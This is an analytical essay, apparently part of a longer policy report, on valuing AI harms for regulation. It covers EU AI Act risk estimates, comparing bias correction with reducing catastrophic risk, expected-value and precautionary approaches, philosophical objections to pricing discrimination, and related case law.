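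The second decision seems to need more than a ranking. If a safeguard costs companies €50 million and makes serious violations less likely, an official has to judge whether the improvement is worth the cost. Either answer sets a minimum or maximum value on the violations prevented, as the American decision on wider toilet rooms did for dignity.

### How companies could manipulate the estimates

The Act leaves much of the risk assessment to the companies that build or use AI systems, and they have an interest in finding that the risk is low. Gasiola and colleagues call the danger that companies will skew the assessment "risk hacking". Companies could do this without false data because the definition of risk leaves so much open.

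For example, a company can choose the event whose probability it reports. Each year the bank's model wrongly denies loans to 2,000 of 100,000 applicants, all of them among the 20,000 applicants in group B. The probability of harm is 2% per application and 10% per applicant in group B, and the probability that at least one person suffers discrimination during the year is practically 100%. All three figures are correct. The bank could not use them to avoid the high-risk category, because the Act allows no exemption for systems that profile individuals. But it would still have to estimate risks when deciding which safeguards are enough.

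A company can also avoid looking for harm. If it estimates probability by counting past cases and has recorded none, its estimates of both probability and risk are zero, however severe the harm would be. This rewards companies for collecting little data.

One remedy is to use a cautious upper estimate. If a company tests 300 cases and finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 30,000 harmless tests, the upper limit falls to 0.01%. A company that had to report the upper limit would gain from testing more. Gasiola and colleagues mention upper estimates as one option but don't think any single interpretation of probability suits every case. They recommend that companies report estimates under several interpretations, which would at least make the bank disclose all three of its figures. Reporting several estimates would also cost more,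 and they note that small companies already struggle to afford measuring probabilities.

### The view that rights cannot be scored

Some legal scholars worry that measuring the value of a fundamental right may be a contradiction in terms. Gasiola and colleagues attribute this concern to work by Raphaël Gellert, by Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, and by Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos. Yeung and Bygrave describe rights as moral boundaries on what governments and companies may do. On that view, a company that violates a right has done something impermissible, even if the violation scores low for severity. Malgieri and Santos do accept that assessors can judge how serious an interference with a right is, based on both its objective effects and how the people affected experience it.

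Gasiola and colleagues reply that regulators must classify systems unless they impose the same rules on all of them. Courts also have to judge how serious an interference is before they can decide whether it is proportionate to its purpose. This is a good answer to the claim that rights don't come in degrees. Reading one message without permission is plainly a smaller intrusion than monitoring someone for years. But it doesn't show that a violation of one person's right can be exchanged for money or for somebody else's safety, which adding these harms on a common scale would require.

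Their own scheme limits such exchanges. They hold that when an AI system interferes with the recognised core of a fundamental right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose and can justify a ban, whatever the burden on companies. The only exception is when the interference is very unlikely, in which case the regulator may impose strict requirements instead.

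## Comparing a bias correction with a small cut in catastrophic risk

Suppose a regulator has $100 million to spend next year and can afford only one of two programmes. All the figures are invented. Programme A corrects an AI hiring system that wrongly rejects 20,000 people a year because of their ethnicity. Each rejection does $5,500 of harm, so the programme is worth $110 million. Programme B pays for safety measures that lower the chance of an AI disaster by one in ten million. The disaster would kill 330 million people, about the population of the United States, so the programme avoids 33 expected deaths. If avoiding each death is valued at $10 million, the programme is worth $330 million.

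On these figures, B is worth three times as much as A. The table shows what happens under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Programme A | Programme B | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $110 million | $330 million | B, by 3 to 1 |
| B cuts the risk by one in a hundred million | $110 million | $33 million | A, by 3.3 to 1 |
| A's beneficiaries have a welfare weight of 3 | $330 million | $330 million | Tie |
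| Each death costs 40 years of life at $100,000 a year | $110 million | $132 million | B, by 1.2 to 1 |
| Welfare weight of 3 and 40 years of life | $330 million | $132 million | A, by 2.5 to 1 |

None of these assumptions is extreme. The UK government's formula gives a weight of 3 to people whose income is about 43% of the national median, and B keeps a weight of 1 because officials use the same average value for everyone's life.

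The cut in risk is the hardest input to defend. The two programmes are equally good if B lowers the risk by one in 30 million. If safety spending works as well as Shulman and Thornley assumed, $100 million would cut the risk by one in 4 million, and B would be much better. In the baseline of Jones's model, the same sum would cut it by at most about one in 80 million, and A would be better. The regulator can check programme A within a year by comparing rejections before and after the correction, but a similar check on programme B would take millions of years of records.

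### Sure losses and thin risks

Programme B is worth $1 to each of the 330 million people it protects, while programme A is worth $5,500 to each of 20,000 people. Expected harm compares only the totals. In *Quantifying Harm*, Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern argue that comparing totals can lead to conclusions most people would reject.

They start by measuring harm from a default, which is roughly the outcome a person can reasonably expect:

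harm = (the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is worse) − the actual outcome

If the result is negative, the harm is zero. Suppose a waiter can expect a $20 tip and a customer leaves $1. If the customer had only $5, the harm is $4. If she had $30, the harm is $19. A $20 tip would have done no harm, although the waiter would have preferred $30.

The default can determine whether programme A prevents any harm. Each wrongful rejection harms someone if applicants can expect a fair assessment, but not if they can expect only what the biased system already gives them. In the second case, correcting the system benefits applicants without preventing harm. Beckers and colleagues let defaults shift in this way. In one of their examples, a patient is used to a medicine that keeps him stable without curing him, so his present health becomes the default and risky surgery looks harmful. The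 choice of default matters less for programme B, because nearly everyone can expect to stay alive. Beckers and colleagues reject a rival account in which the default is whatever happens if a doctor does nothing, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. Under that account, a regulator could likewise fund neither programme and claim to have done no harm.

Their next change concerns probability. They replace each probability p with a weighted version, w(p), before multiplying:

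weighted expected harm = Σ w(p) × harm

Their example is a driverless car that can travel at the speed limit, with a one in a million chance of a fatal crash, or at 80% of the limit, with half that chance. They give a quick, safe trip a value of 1, a slow, safe one 0.9 and a fatal crash minus 1,000,000. Compared with the other speed, driving at the limit does about 0.5 units of expected harm and driving slowly does 0.1, so the car should drive slowly. Most people prefer the faster car even after hearing the odds. The calculation matches this preference if w treats a one in 2 million chance as zero.

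Weighting makes a large difference to programme B. Suppose the disaster has a one in ten million chance of happening and the programme removes it entirely. The programme is worth nothing if people treat that chance as zero, but $3.3 billion, or 30 times as much as A, if they treat it as one in a million. The starting risk also matters. Removing a one in ten million risk lowers expected harm by the same amount as cutting a 1% risk by one in ten million, but if w is the square root of the probability, the first counts as a cut of 0.00032 and the second as a cut of only 0.0000005.

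Beckers and colleagues suggest that people tend to underweight risks they know from experience, such as driving, and overweight risks they know from descriptions. They use this to explain a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. People seem to think it is worse for 5 million people each to run a one in a million risk of death than for one person to die. Yet they also think it is worse for 5 million people to have headaches than to run the same risk by driving out for painkillers. The odds are the same, but Norcross's argument for the first judgement involves poisonous gas, which people find much more frightening than driving. An AI catastrophe is also a risk people know from descriptions.

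This account of how people judge risks is plausible, but it is a poor reason to copy their judgements. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, apparently because they overweighted the risk of another attack, and road deaths rose. A regulator who used the public's weights would repeat such mistakes on a larger scale. She would also need to know which weights to use, and Beckers and colleagues accept that people can ignore a small probability in one setting and exaggerate the same probability in another.

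Probability weighting also does not capture the unease people feel when a policy singles someone out. Many people are more troubled by a policy that is certain to harm one particular person in a thousand than by one that gives all thousand a 0.1% chance of the same harm. But if they overweight the 0.1% chance as 1%, the second policy scores 10 units of harm and the first scores 1.

Beckers and colleagues deal with this separately, by adding a fixed penalty when a policy leaves an identifiable group with much more harm per person than the population as a whole. In the worked example, funding A leaves everyone with the risk that B would have removed, worth $1 per person. Funding B leaves one ethnic group with $110 million of harm. If this harm triggers the penalty, the regulator should fund A whenever the penalty exceeds $220 million.

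This is one of the few formulas in which discrimination counts for more than its effects on individuals. But someone has to list the protected groups in advance and choose the size of the penalty, because the formula doesn't specify either. The penalty is also the same whether the hiring system rejects 20,000 people or 200,000. It doesn't apply to a catastrophe that kills everyone, because no group does worse than another.

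### Why the values of separate catastrophes do not add up

If the regulator had $200 million, she could fund both programmes, and their combined value would be $440 million. Their values can be added because the programmes are tiny compared with the economy. Martin and Pindyck (2015) use a simple example in *Averting Catastrophes* to show that adding fails for projects large enough to change how rich society is.

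In a simple example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at the same future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Society can avert either one by giving up a fixed share of consumption both today and at that date. Welfare in each period is minus one divided by consumption, so each further loss hurts more than the one before. People would give up to 40% of consumption to avert one catastrophe. To avert both, they would give up to 60%, not 80%, because further sacrifices are much more painful after they have already given up 40%.

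Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35%. Taken separately, both projects pass a cost-benefit test, because 40% is more than 35%. The table shows the effect on welfare, with consumption today set at 1 before any spending.

| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

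Society does best by averting one catastrophe and accepting the other. Dealing with the worst threat first and then reconsidering can also go wrong. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes where averting the first offers by far the largest benefit for its cost, yet the best policy is to avert only the other two.

Large estimates for AI are hard to combine with estimates for other threats. Growiec and Prettner calculated that people might permanently give up 87.5% of their consumption to remove a 10% risk of extinction from AI. If an engineered pandemic posed the same risk, the two figures would add up to 175% of consumption. An official who wants a total for several catastrophes has to value them together, taking into account what society would have left after paying to avoid the others.

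A second threat can also raise the value of averting the first. In the example, people would give up only 33% to avert a catastrophe if it were the only one, because they would expect to be richer later and so to need the money less. This applies to disasters that make survivors poorer. Other threats usually lower the value of averting extinction, since saving people from one disaster is worth less if another is likely to kill them soon afterwards.

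### When the largest stakes decide everything

Programme B has a finite value partly because the example caps deaths at 330 million and the value of each death at $10 million. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how much can depend on such limits. He proved that, under certain conditions, the expected cost of catastrophes grows without limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

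The argument depends on whether the probability of disasters falls faster than their harm grows. Data on how widely future outcomes might vary are limited, and allowing for this makes extreme outcomes more likely than a bell curve would suggest, a pattern called a fat tail. Worse outcomes also make each remaining dollar more valuable. With a risk aversion of 2, the exponent Weitzman uses for illustration, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much as it is today if a disaster cuts consumption to a tenth of its present level, 10,000 times as much at a hundredth, and 1,000,000 times as much at a thousandth.

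Suppose the mildest of these disasters has a 1% chance and makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable, and each worse disaster multiplies that value by another 100. If each disaster is a thousand times less likely than the one before, the first three add 1, 0.1 and 0.01 to the expected value of an extra dollar in the future, and the total approaches about 1.1. If each is only ten times less likely, they add 1, 10 and 100, and the total grows without limit. The least likely disasters then matter most, although people know least about them.

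Weitzman keeps values finite by setting a floor under consumption, which he ties to something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation. If that value is about 100 times yearly consumption per person, the floor is 1% of today's consumption; at 1,000 times, it is 0.1%. Under his theorem, the expected cost rises without limit as this value rises. A cap therefore makes the expected cost finite, but the result depends on the cap, which nobody knows how to set. Weitzman (2011) later told critics that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to their technical details.

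The economist William Nordhaus thought the theorem's conditions too special to overturn ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In the theorem's usual version, extinction is infinitely bad. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) points out that society would then pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, no matter how small the chance of a collision. If extinction instead costs $10 million for each of 8 billion people, the same spending is worthwhile only when the chance is at least 1 in 8,000.

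Nordhaus also estimated how fat the tail is, using changes in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He summarised it with a number k, where a fall ten times as severe is 10^k times less likely, and his estimates of k ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. He concluded that with k at 3, the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4. By this definition of k, the threshold should be 3, because at that level of risk aversion a fall ten times as severe makes a dollar a thousand times more valuable, which offsets its being a thousand times less likely. That threshold is still above Weitzman's value of 2, so Nordhaus's conclusion holds, though only narrowly with his lowest estimates of k.

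Nordhaus's evidence is much less reassuring for AI. The falls in output in his data came mostly from wars and swings in commodity prices, and no country in the data lost its entire population. For climate change, he could also use 400,000 years of ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. Nordhaus also lists "robotic enslavement" among the possible disasters that justify careful attention to extreme outcomes.

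His most useful point for the regulator is that the theorem does not compare policies. If the very worst disasters would happen whatever she did, they add the same loss to both programmes and cancel out. She needs to know how much difference B makes, which may be small even if the total risk is enormous.

Counting future generations increases the value of programme B further. Suppose the disaster would end humanity instead of killing 330 million people. Bostrom describes a scenario in which one billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, which makes 10^16 future lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the chance of losing them by one in ten million saves a billion expected lives. If each life is valued at $10 million, B is worth $10 quadrillion, about 90 million times as much as A. B would still be worth more than A if it cut the risk by only one in 900 trillion.

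Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if even the tiniest chance of a large enough gain can outweigh any ordinary good. Maximising expected value is fanatical when the possible gains have no upper limit. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, built two models in which the effects of present actions become harder to predict over time. The case for prioritising the far future remained strong for someone willing to maximise expected value, but on some plausible assumptions it depended on minuscule probabilities of astronomical gains.

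Some of the largest figures are also misleading. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that Bostrom's calculation makes sense only for a cut in the total risk over a billion years. Even a small cut in that total would require an enormous fall in the risk per century. For humanity to have a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction per century would have to stay below about two in a million. Many people who worry about extinction put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%, and Thorstad doubts that anything done today could lower the risk so far in distant centuries.

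If the risk stays the same in every later century, surviving this one gives humanity much less extra time. It can expect about five more centuries, counting this one, at a risk of 20% per century, and about a hundred at 1%. The table applies this to programme B, with Bostrom's population of a billion in the last three rows.

| What programme B protects | Expected lives saved | Value |
|---|---|---|
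| 330 million people alive now | 33 | $330 million |
| Future generations, 20% risk per century | 500 | $5 billion |
| Future generations, 1% risk per century | 10,000 | $100 billion |
| Future generations, a billion years without further risk | 1 billion | $10 quadrillion |

B still beats A in every row, but the regulator no longer has to rank B above almost everything else a government does. Thorstad finds a similar drop in the estimated value of biosecurity spending. Under one model in a published estimate, spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1% saves a year of life for $18 to $50. When he assumes a 20% total risk per century and counts only the cut in this century's risk, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for good global health charities.

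Under his correction, a high risk of extinction that continues for ever makes prevention less valuable, even though people often cite a high risk as a reason to spend more on prevention. The larger estimates hold if the dangerous period is brief and humanity will be much safer afterwards. Anyone who values programme B in the quadrillions is therefore relying on a forecast about distant centuries as well as one about AI.

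Governments could avoid fanaticism by ignoring probabilities below some threshold. American agencies have sometimes done so, and Phillips-Robins (2022) notes in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that the Supreme Court has in some circumstances allowed them to treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. He proposes telling agencies not to dismiss a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary cutoff. The worked example supports this proposal. With a cutoff of one in a million, programme B is worth nothing, and so are 999 similar programmes, although together the thousand might reduce the risk by one in 10,000. The regulator would also have to decide whether to apply the cutoff to the reduction in risk, which is one in ten million, or to the risk of the disaster itself, which could be 1%.

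Leaving future generations out of the main total is a simpler answer for a public budget. Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the far future, because the same reasoning would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They and Jones find a case for substantial spending without counting future generations, although that case depends on the disputed assumptions about what spending achieves. A regulator who counts future people should at least report that result separately, so that readers can see how much of programme B's value comes from them.

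### Cost-benefit analysis or precaution

Some legal scholars think these difficulties show that cost-benefit analysis is the wrong tool for AI catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's risk of extinction. It bases this on the human right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which governments should not delay protection against serious and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that justifies maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

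Maximin, applied strictly, favours the bias correction in the worked example. The worst case under either programme includes 330 million deaths, because programme B makes the disaster slightly less likely but does not rule it out. Programme A's worst case is better because 20,000 people get a fair assessment before the disaster. Maximin would favour B only if B removed the possibility of disaster. The rule therefore suits decisions such as whether to ban a technology, but it gives no weight to making a disaster less likely, which is all that most safety work can do.

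Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has long defended cost-benefit analysis, gives precaution a limited role in *‘We simply do not know’*. He distinguishes risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from Knightian uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but not their probabilities. Often they can at least set bounds on the probabilities, and a break-even calculation may then be enough to make a choice. If programme B cuts the risk by between one in 20 million and one in ten million, it is worth $165 million to $330 million and beats A throughout the range. If the lower bound is one in a hundred million, B is worth $33 million to $330 million, and the calculation does not show which programme is better.

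When uncertainty has no useful bounds, Sunstein draws on conditions that John Rawls set for maximin and that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied to the precautionary principle. Maximin makes sense when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up to avoid it. Gardiner's example is a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it seems sensible to take the second gamble and give up the chance of an extra $50.

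Sunstein accepts the example but doubts that real policies often resemble it. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean giving up large gains in health, safety and income. He notes that earlier writers used similar arguments against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and thinks those examples now look badly out of date. Maximin also gives poor guidance when there are many threats. A society that spent heavily to remove each of 20 possible catastrophes might have nothing left for dangers that are less extreme but far more likely. Gardiner limits the rule to credible threats, but deciding which threats are credible already requires some judgement about probability.

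John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, opposed restrictions on AI for more practical reasons. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he argued that governments should support the development of safe AI instead of trying to prohibit dangerous kinds, partly because no country could be sure that its rivals were obeying a ban. His argument favours spending on programmes like B, but it doesn't address what a government should do if a company is about to release a system that existing safety research cannot make safe.

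Phillips-Robins goes further than Sunstein and denies that officials ever face uncertainty so deep that they can't assign probabilities. People who refuse to estimate the chance of a terrorist attack still decide whether to take the subway, and taking it implies that they think the chance is small. He also cites the Dutch book argument, which shows how someone with inconsistent probabilities can lose money whatever happens. Suppose such a person will sell a ticket that pays $1 if an AI catastrophe happens for 10 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't for 80 cents. A buyer of both pays 90 cents and is certain to collect $1.

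Sunstein replies that the probability implied by a choice isn't necessarily a good guide to action. His two dogs' choices also imply probabilities, he writes, but the dogs can still face real uncertainty. He seems right, because the Dutch book argument requires the regulator's probabilities to be consistent, not accurate. She can consistently believe either that programme B cuts the risk by one in ten million or that it cuts it by one in a hundred million, and the two beliefs lead to opposite decisions.

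A stronger argument from Phillips-Robins is that the precautionary principle is too vague. A government can use it to justify acting against AI risk, but not to decide whether to spend $100 million or $100 billion, or which protections for job applicants to give up in return. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, made a similar point in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). He accepted that unknown probabilities make expected values harder to use, but warned that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way to think about the scale of extinction. When a result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, however, Phillips-Robins would require agencies to justify the policy in words as well as numbers.

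The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Sunstein would have regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much they would lose by guarding against it. Both questions concern costs and benefits, and regulators can often answer them roughly without probabilities. He concludes that strong protection is reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If governments end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". That is easier to accept when everyone shares the burden. If the regulator funds programme B for this reason and it proves unnecessary, the burden will have fallen on the 20,000 rejected applicants.

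## The objection that discrimination is a wrong and not a cost

Every calculation so far has treated the harm to people whom an AI system rejects as an amount that a large enough benefit could outweigh. Many philosophers and lawyers think discrimination should not be treated this way, but only some of their reasons are objections to measuring it at all.

Suppose a company takes on 1,000 warehouse workers a year and uses an AI model to predict how long each applicant will stay. Members of ethnic group B leave a little sooner on average, so the model predicts better when it takes ethnicity into account. With ethnicity included, the company hires 200 fewer people from group B and 200 more from group A, and its output rises by £3 million a year. Each of the 200 people it now turns down loses £5,000 in pay before finding other work, and each extra person from group A gains £5,000. If the insult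 is also worth £5,000 per person, the model passes a cost-benefit test:

£3 million + £1 million − £1 million − £1 million = £2 million a year

The model would fail the test if the insult were valued at more than £15,000 per person, or if group B had a welfare weight above 2. But that result would do little to satisfy people who think the company must not discriminate at all, because it implies that a more profitable model would have been acceptable.

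### Rights as limits on the pursuit of total benefit

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, which limit how people may pursue their goals and are not goals themselves. The difference matters when one violation would prevent several others. Suppose the company would spend its extra £3 million on training other employers, and this would prevent 500 acts of discrimination a year. If discrimination were simply a cost to minimize, committing 200 acts to prevent 500 would be justified. A side constraint would still forbid the 200. Nozick's reason was that people lead separate lives. The rejected applicants lose so that others can gain, and no larger being experiences both the loss and the gain.

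Nozick's theory supplies the form of this argument but not a right against discrimination. He cared most about property and free contract, and denied that people have a general right to equal opportunity that limits what others may do with their own property. On his view, a private company could probably hire whomever it liked. A constraint against discrimination therefore has to be defended on other grounds.

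Ronald Dworkin offered grounds for this objection in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where he argued that governments must treat everyone with equal concern and respect. He called rights trumps, meaning that a gain to the community as a whole is not a good enough reason to deny someone what a right protects. Dworkin did not treat rights as absolute, since he allowed that an unusually urgent goal could override them, but £3 million of warehouse output is not such a goal.

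Dworkin accepted that ethnicity may sometimes affect a selection. He distinguished treating people as equals from treating them identically, and defended university admissions programmes that favoured minority applicants. He objected to ordinary discrimination partly because its supposed public benefits usually depend on prejudice, which he would have excluded from the calculation. This argument is harder to apply to the hiring model, because the model's benefit comes from an accurate prediction. However, if members of group B leave sooner because their colleagues mistreat them, the £3 million benefit depends on prejudice after all.

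A common reply to both philosophers is that rights conflict, so someone still has to rank them. The company needs data on applicants' ethnicity to find out whether its model is biased, but some applicants would rather keep that private. A regulator who can afford only ten investigations a year has to leave some victims unprotected. Jeremy Waldron argued in *Rights in Conflict* (1989) that these conflicts are common once rights create duties to protect people as well as to leave them alone. Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein added in *The Cost of Rights* (1999) that taxpayers have to fund the courts and police who enforce even the simplest rights.

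Nozick could answer that duties not to do something never conflict, because a person can obey all of them at once. That seems right for the company, which doesn't need to rank anything to stop using ethnicity. But it doesn't help the regulator, who has to decide which violations to stop first. To do that, she can use estimates of how many people each employer wrongly rejects and how much they lose. Ranking violations for enforcement doesn't commit her to letting an employer discriminate in exchange for higher output.

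### Goods that a price may distort

Elizabeth Anderson objects to using money as the unit. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value things in different ways, such as using, respecting or loving them, and that a price suits only the things we properly value for their use. Suppose the company offers each applicant from group B £10,000 to accept the biased model, and many who need the money agree. An economist might infer that fair treatment was worth no more than £10,000 to them. On Anderson's view, they may have been meeting an obligation to support their families, without judging what their equal standing is worth. She makes a similar criticism of studies that infer the value of life from the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs.

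In *Pricing the Priceless* (2002), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling criticised the pricing of health and nature. They point out that the value of a statistical life is not a price in the ordinary sense, because nobody can pay it to buy the right to kill someone. Likewise, an employer can't buy the right to discriminate by setting aside £15,000 per applicant. Ackerman and Heinzerling prefer rules like those that make factories install the best available pollution controls, which officials can write without pricing health. A similar rule for hiring would require companies to use the least discriminatory model that meets their needs. But a company may say the fairer model costs too much, and an official then has to decide how much the company should have to spend.

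Philosophers call two goods incommensurable when no single unit can measure both. Joseph Raz gives a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose an applicant has two job offers. One company assessed her fairly and offers £30,000. The other first rejected her because of her ethnicity, relented when she complained, and now offers £34,000. She thinks neither offer is better. If they were equal, another £100 from the second company should make its offer better. If she still thinks neither is better, the offers are neither equal nor ranked, and no sum of money can represent the difference between them. A sceptic could say that she is unsure what she prefers, and that another £20,000 would make her prefer the second offer.

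Defenders of pricing reply that officials who refuse to set a price still imply one through their decisions, as the Department of Justice did with its wider toilet rooms. Sunstein and others add that unstated prices tend to be inconsistent. Suppose an official funds a £2 million programme that spares 500 people from discrimination and rejects a £1 million programme that would spare 1,000. She has paid £4,000 per person in one case and refused to pay £1,000 in the other.

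This is a good argument for counting, but she could have seen her mistake by dividing each budget by the number of people, without pricing discrimination. She needs a price only when the alternative is different in kind, such as higher output or fewer deaths.

Matthew Adler and Eric Posner give a better answer to Anderson in *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), where they defend the method as a rough procedure for finding out which policies make people better off overall, not as a complete theory of what is right. An official who follows them can write £5,000 next to an insult without believing that the money would replace what the person lost. This answers much of the worry about what a price expresses, but less of the worry about how people use the number afterwards, since a busy official may see only the final total.

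Measuring harm in a unit other than money would meet another part of the objection. Franklin, in *Respecting Equality in Economic Option Appraisal*, argues that willingness to pay undervalues the lives of disadvantaged people even after analysts adjust it for income. He proposes asking how much expected lifetime each person would give up for a benefit, and counting everyone's time equally. If a rich applicant and a poor one would each give up two days of life to avoid discrimination, the two harms would count equally.

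Franklin deliberately limits his new measure to effects on personal welfare. He treats fair procedure as a separate social value, so the measure still leaves out anything wrong with discrimination apart from those effects.

### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

Deborah Hellman's *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) argues that this extra wrong lies in distinguishing between people in a way that demeans them. An act demeans someone if it treats her as having less moral worth and the person or institution doing it has enough power to put her down. A head teacher who seats pupils by race demeans some of them because of what racial separation has meant in the past, but seating them by surname demeans nobody. Whether the seating is demeaning doesn't depend on the teacher's intentions or the pupils' feelings.

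Whether the hiring model demeans group B therefore depends on its context. If employers have long treated members of the group as unreliable, a model that marks them down for leaving early repeats that judgement, even if the model is accurate. Using ethnicity to correct a model that underestimates group B would have a different meaning. Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that American law may allow more of this kind of use than many people assume.

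Sophia Moreau's *Faces of Inequality* (2020) describes several ways in which discrimination can wrong people. It can subordinate a group, or deny people something they need to take part in society as equals. It can also restrict what she calls deliberative freedom, which is being able to make choices without having to treat one's ethnicity or sex as a burden. An applicant from group B who stops applying for warehouse work because she expects the model to mark her down has lost some of this freedom, even if she likes the job she takes instead.

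If a bank secretly refuses someone a loan because of her ethnicity and she gets the same loan elsewhere, welfare measures miss the wrong, but both theories can explain it. The theories are less helpful for judging how serious a wrong is. People disagree about what a practice means, and an official who knows that two practices are demeaning still doesn't know how much worse one is than the other.

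In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen rejects the idea that disrespect or social meaning explains why discrimination is wrong. He argues that when discrimination is wrong, it is because it makes people worse off than they would otherwise be, and he gives more weight to harms to people who are already badly off. Someone who takes this view can accept that the single harmless refusal is not wrong in itself. A lender that makes thousands of such refusals will seriously harm some applicants, and that is reason enough to condemn the practice.

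On this account, discrimination fits a common scale fairly well, because the weighted harm is all there is to measure. But the account leaves the verdict on the hiring model open, since the model still produces a net gain of £1 million at a welfare weight of 1.5 for group B. A defender of the account could add further harms, such as the effect on children in group B who conclude that employers don't want them, and these might well exceed £1 million. The case against the model would then depend on finding enough harm to outweigh the gain, which Hellman and Moreau want to avoid.

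### Cost as a defence in court

In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case close to the hiring model, in which the statistics were accurate and the saving was real. A city department employed 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more, and the department made them contribute 14.84% more than comparable men.

The Court ruled that this violated Title VII, the American ban on employment discrimination. The statute protects individuals, so even a true generalisation about a group does not justify treating one of its members worse. Many of the women would die sooner than the average man. Those women would have taken home less pay throughout their careers and received nothing extra in return.

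The department objected that men would have to subsidise women if both paid the same. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that all group insurance involves such subsidies, as when healthy workers subsidise the medical care of unhealthy ones and unmarried workers subsidise the pensions of married ones. It also noted that life expectancy differs by race, yet Congress had forbidden employers to classify people by race. The department's cost argument might have succeeded if Title VII had contained a cost defence like the one in price-discrimination law, but Title VII had none.

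Chief Justice Warren Burger argued in dissent that an employer should be free to use reliable statistics about groups, because nobody can know in advance when a particular employee will die. The hiring company could make the same argument about how long an applicant will stay, but its position is weaker because it can also look at each applicant's work history, travel time and preferred hours. In *Manhart*, there was no evidence that the department had considered any factor except sex.

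In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a policy meant to prevent physical harm. A battery maker had excluded fertile women from jobs involving lead, which can damage a fetus. The Court held that neither concern for future children nor the extra cost of employing women could justify the policy. It did not decide whether a cost that threatened the company's survival could.

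Title VII has one exception, where religion, sex or national origin is a "bona fide occupational qualification" that the business reasonably needs. The Court had earlier used it to let Alabama exclude women from some guard jobs in violent maximum-security prisons, because attacks on female guards would also have endangered other people. The majority in *Johnson Controls* said that keeping order is the essence of a guard's job, whereas protecting fetuses is not part of making batteries. Justice Byron White and two colleagues thought this reading was too narrow and would have let employers count costs and risks to third parties. The exception does not cover race, so an American company could not use it to defend a model that gives people lower scores because of their race.

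European judges reached a comparable result on insurance. An EU directive aimed for equal premiums for men and women but let member states make an exception if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. FRA's *CJEU* (2011) records that two individuals and a Belgian consumer organisation challenged this exception in the *Test-Achats* case. JURIST's *Europe court rules insurance companies may not set rates based on gender* (2011) reports that the Court of Justice struck it down for breaching the sex discrimination and equal treatment articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The court's reasoning was narrower than that in *Manhart*. It held that an exception with no end date worked against the directive's own aim of equal premiums.

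British law also prevents employers from justifying direct discrimination by pointing to a benefit, apart from narrow exceptions for particular jobs. Discrimination is direct when an employer treats someone worse because of a characteristic such as ethnicity. *Counting the cost*, a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that employers may, however, be able to justify direct age discrimination, but only with a social policy aim such as fairness between generations.

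### Where judges do weigh costs

British courts are more flexible about indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts one group at a disadvantage. An employer can defend such a rule as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Saving money is not a legitimate aim by itself, but Cliff, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, explains that the Court of Appeal accepted in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020) that an employer may rely on its need to reduce spending because its budget has shrunk.

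The case concerned probation officers whose employer had slowed their pay rises during government austerity, which disadvantaged younger staff. Curtis (2020) reports in *Cost plus* that Heskett, who brought the case, would take 23 years to reach the top of his pay band instead of 8 or 9. He lost the case. It seems hard to distinguish wanting to save money from needing to live within a budget, since an employer can often describe one as the other.

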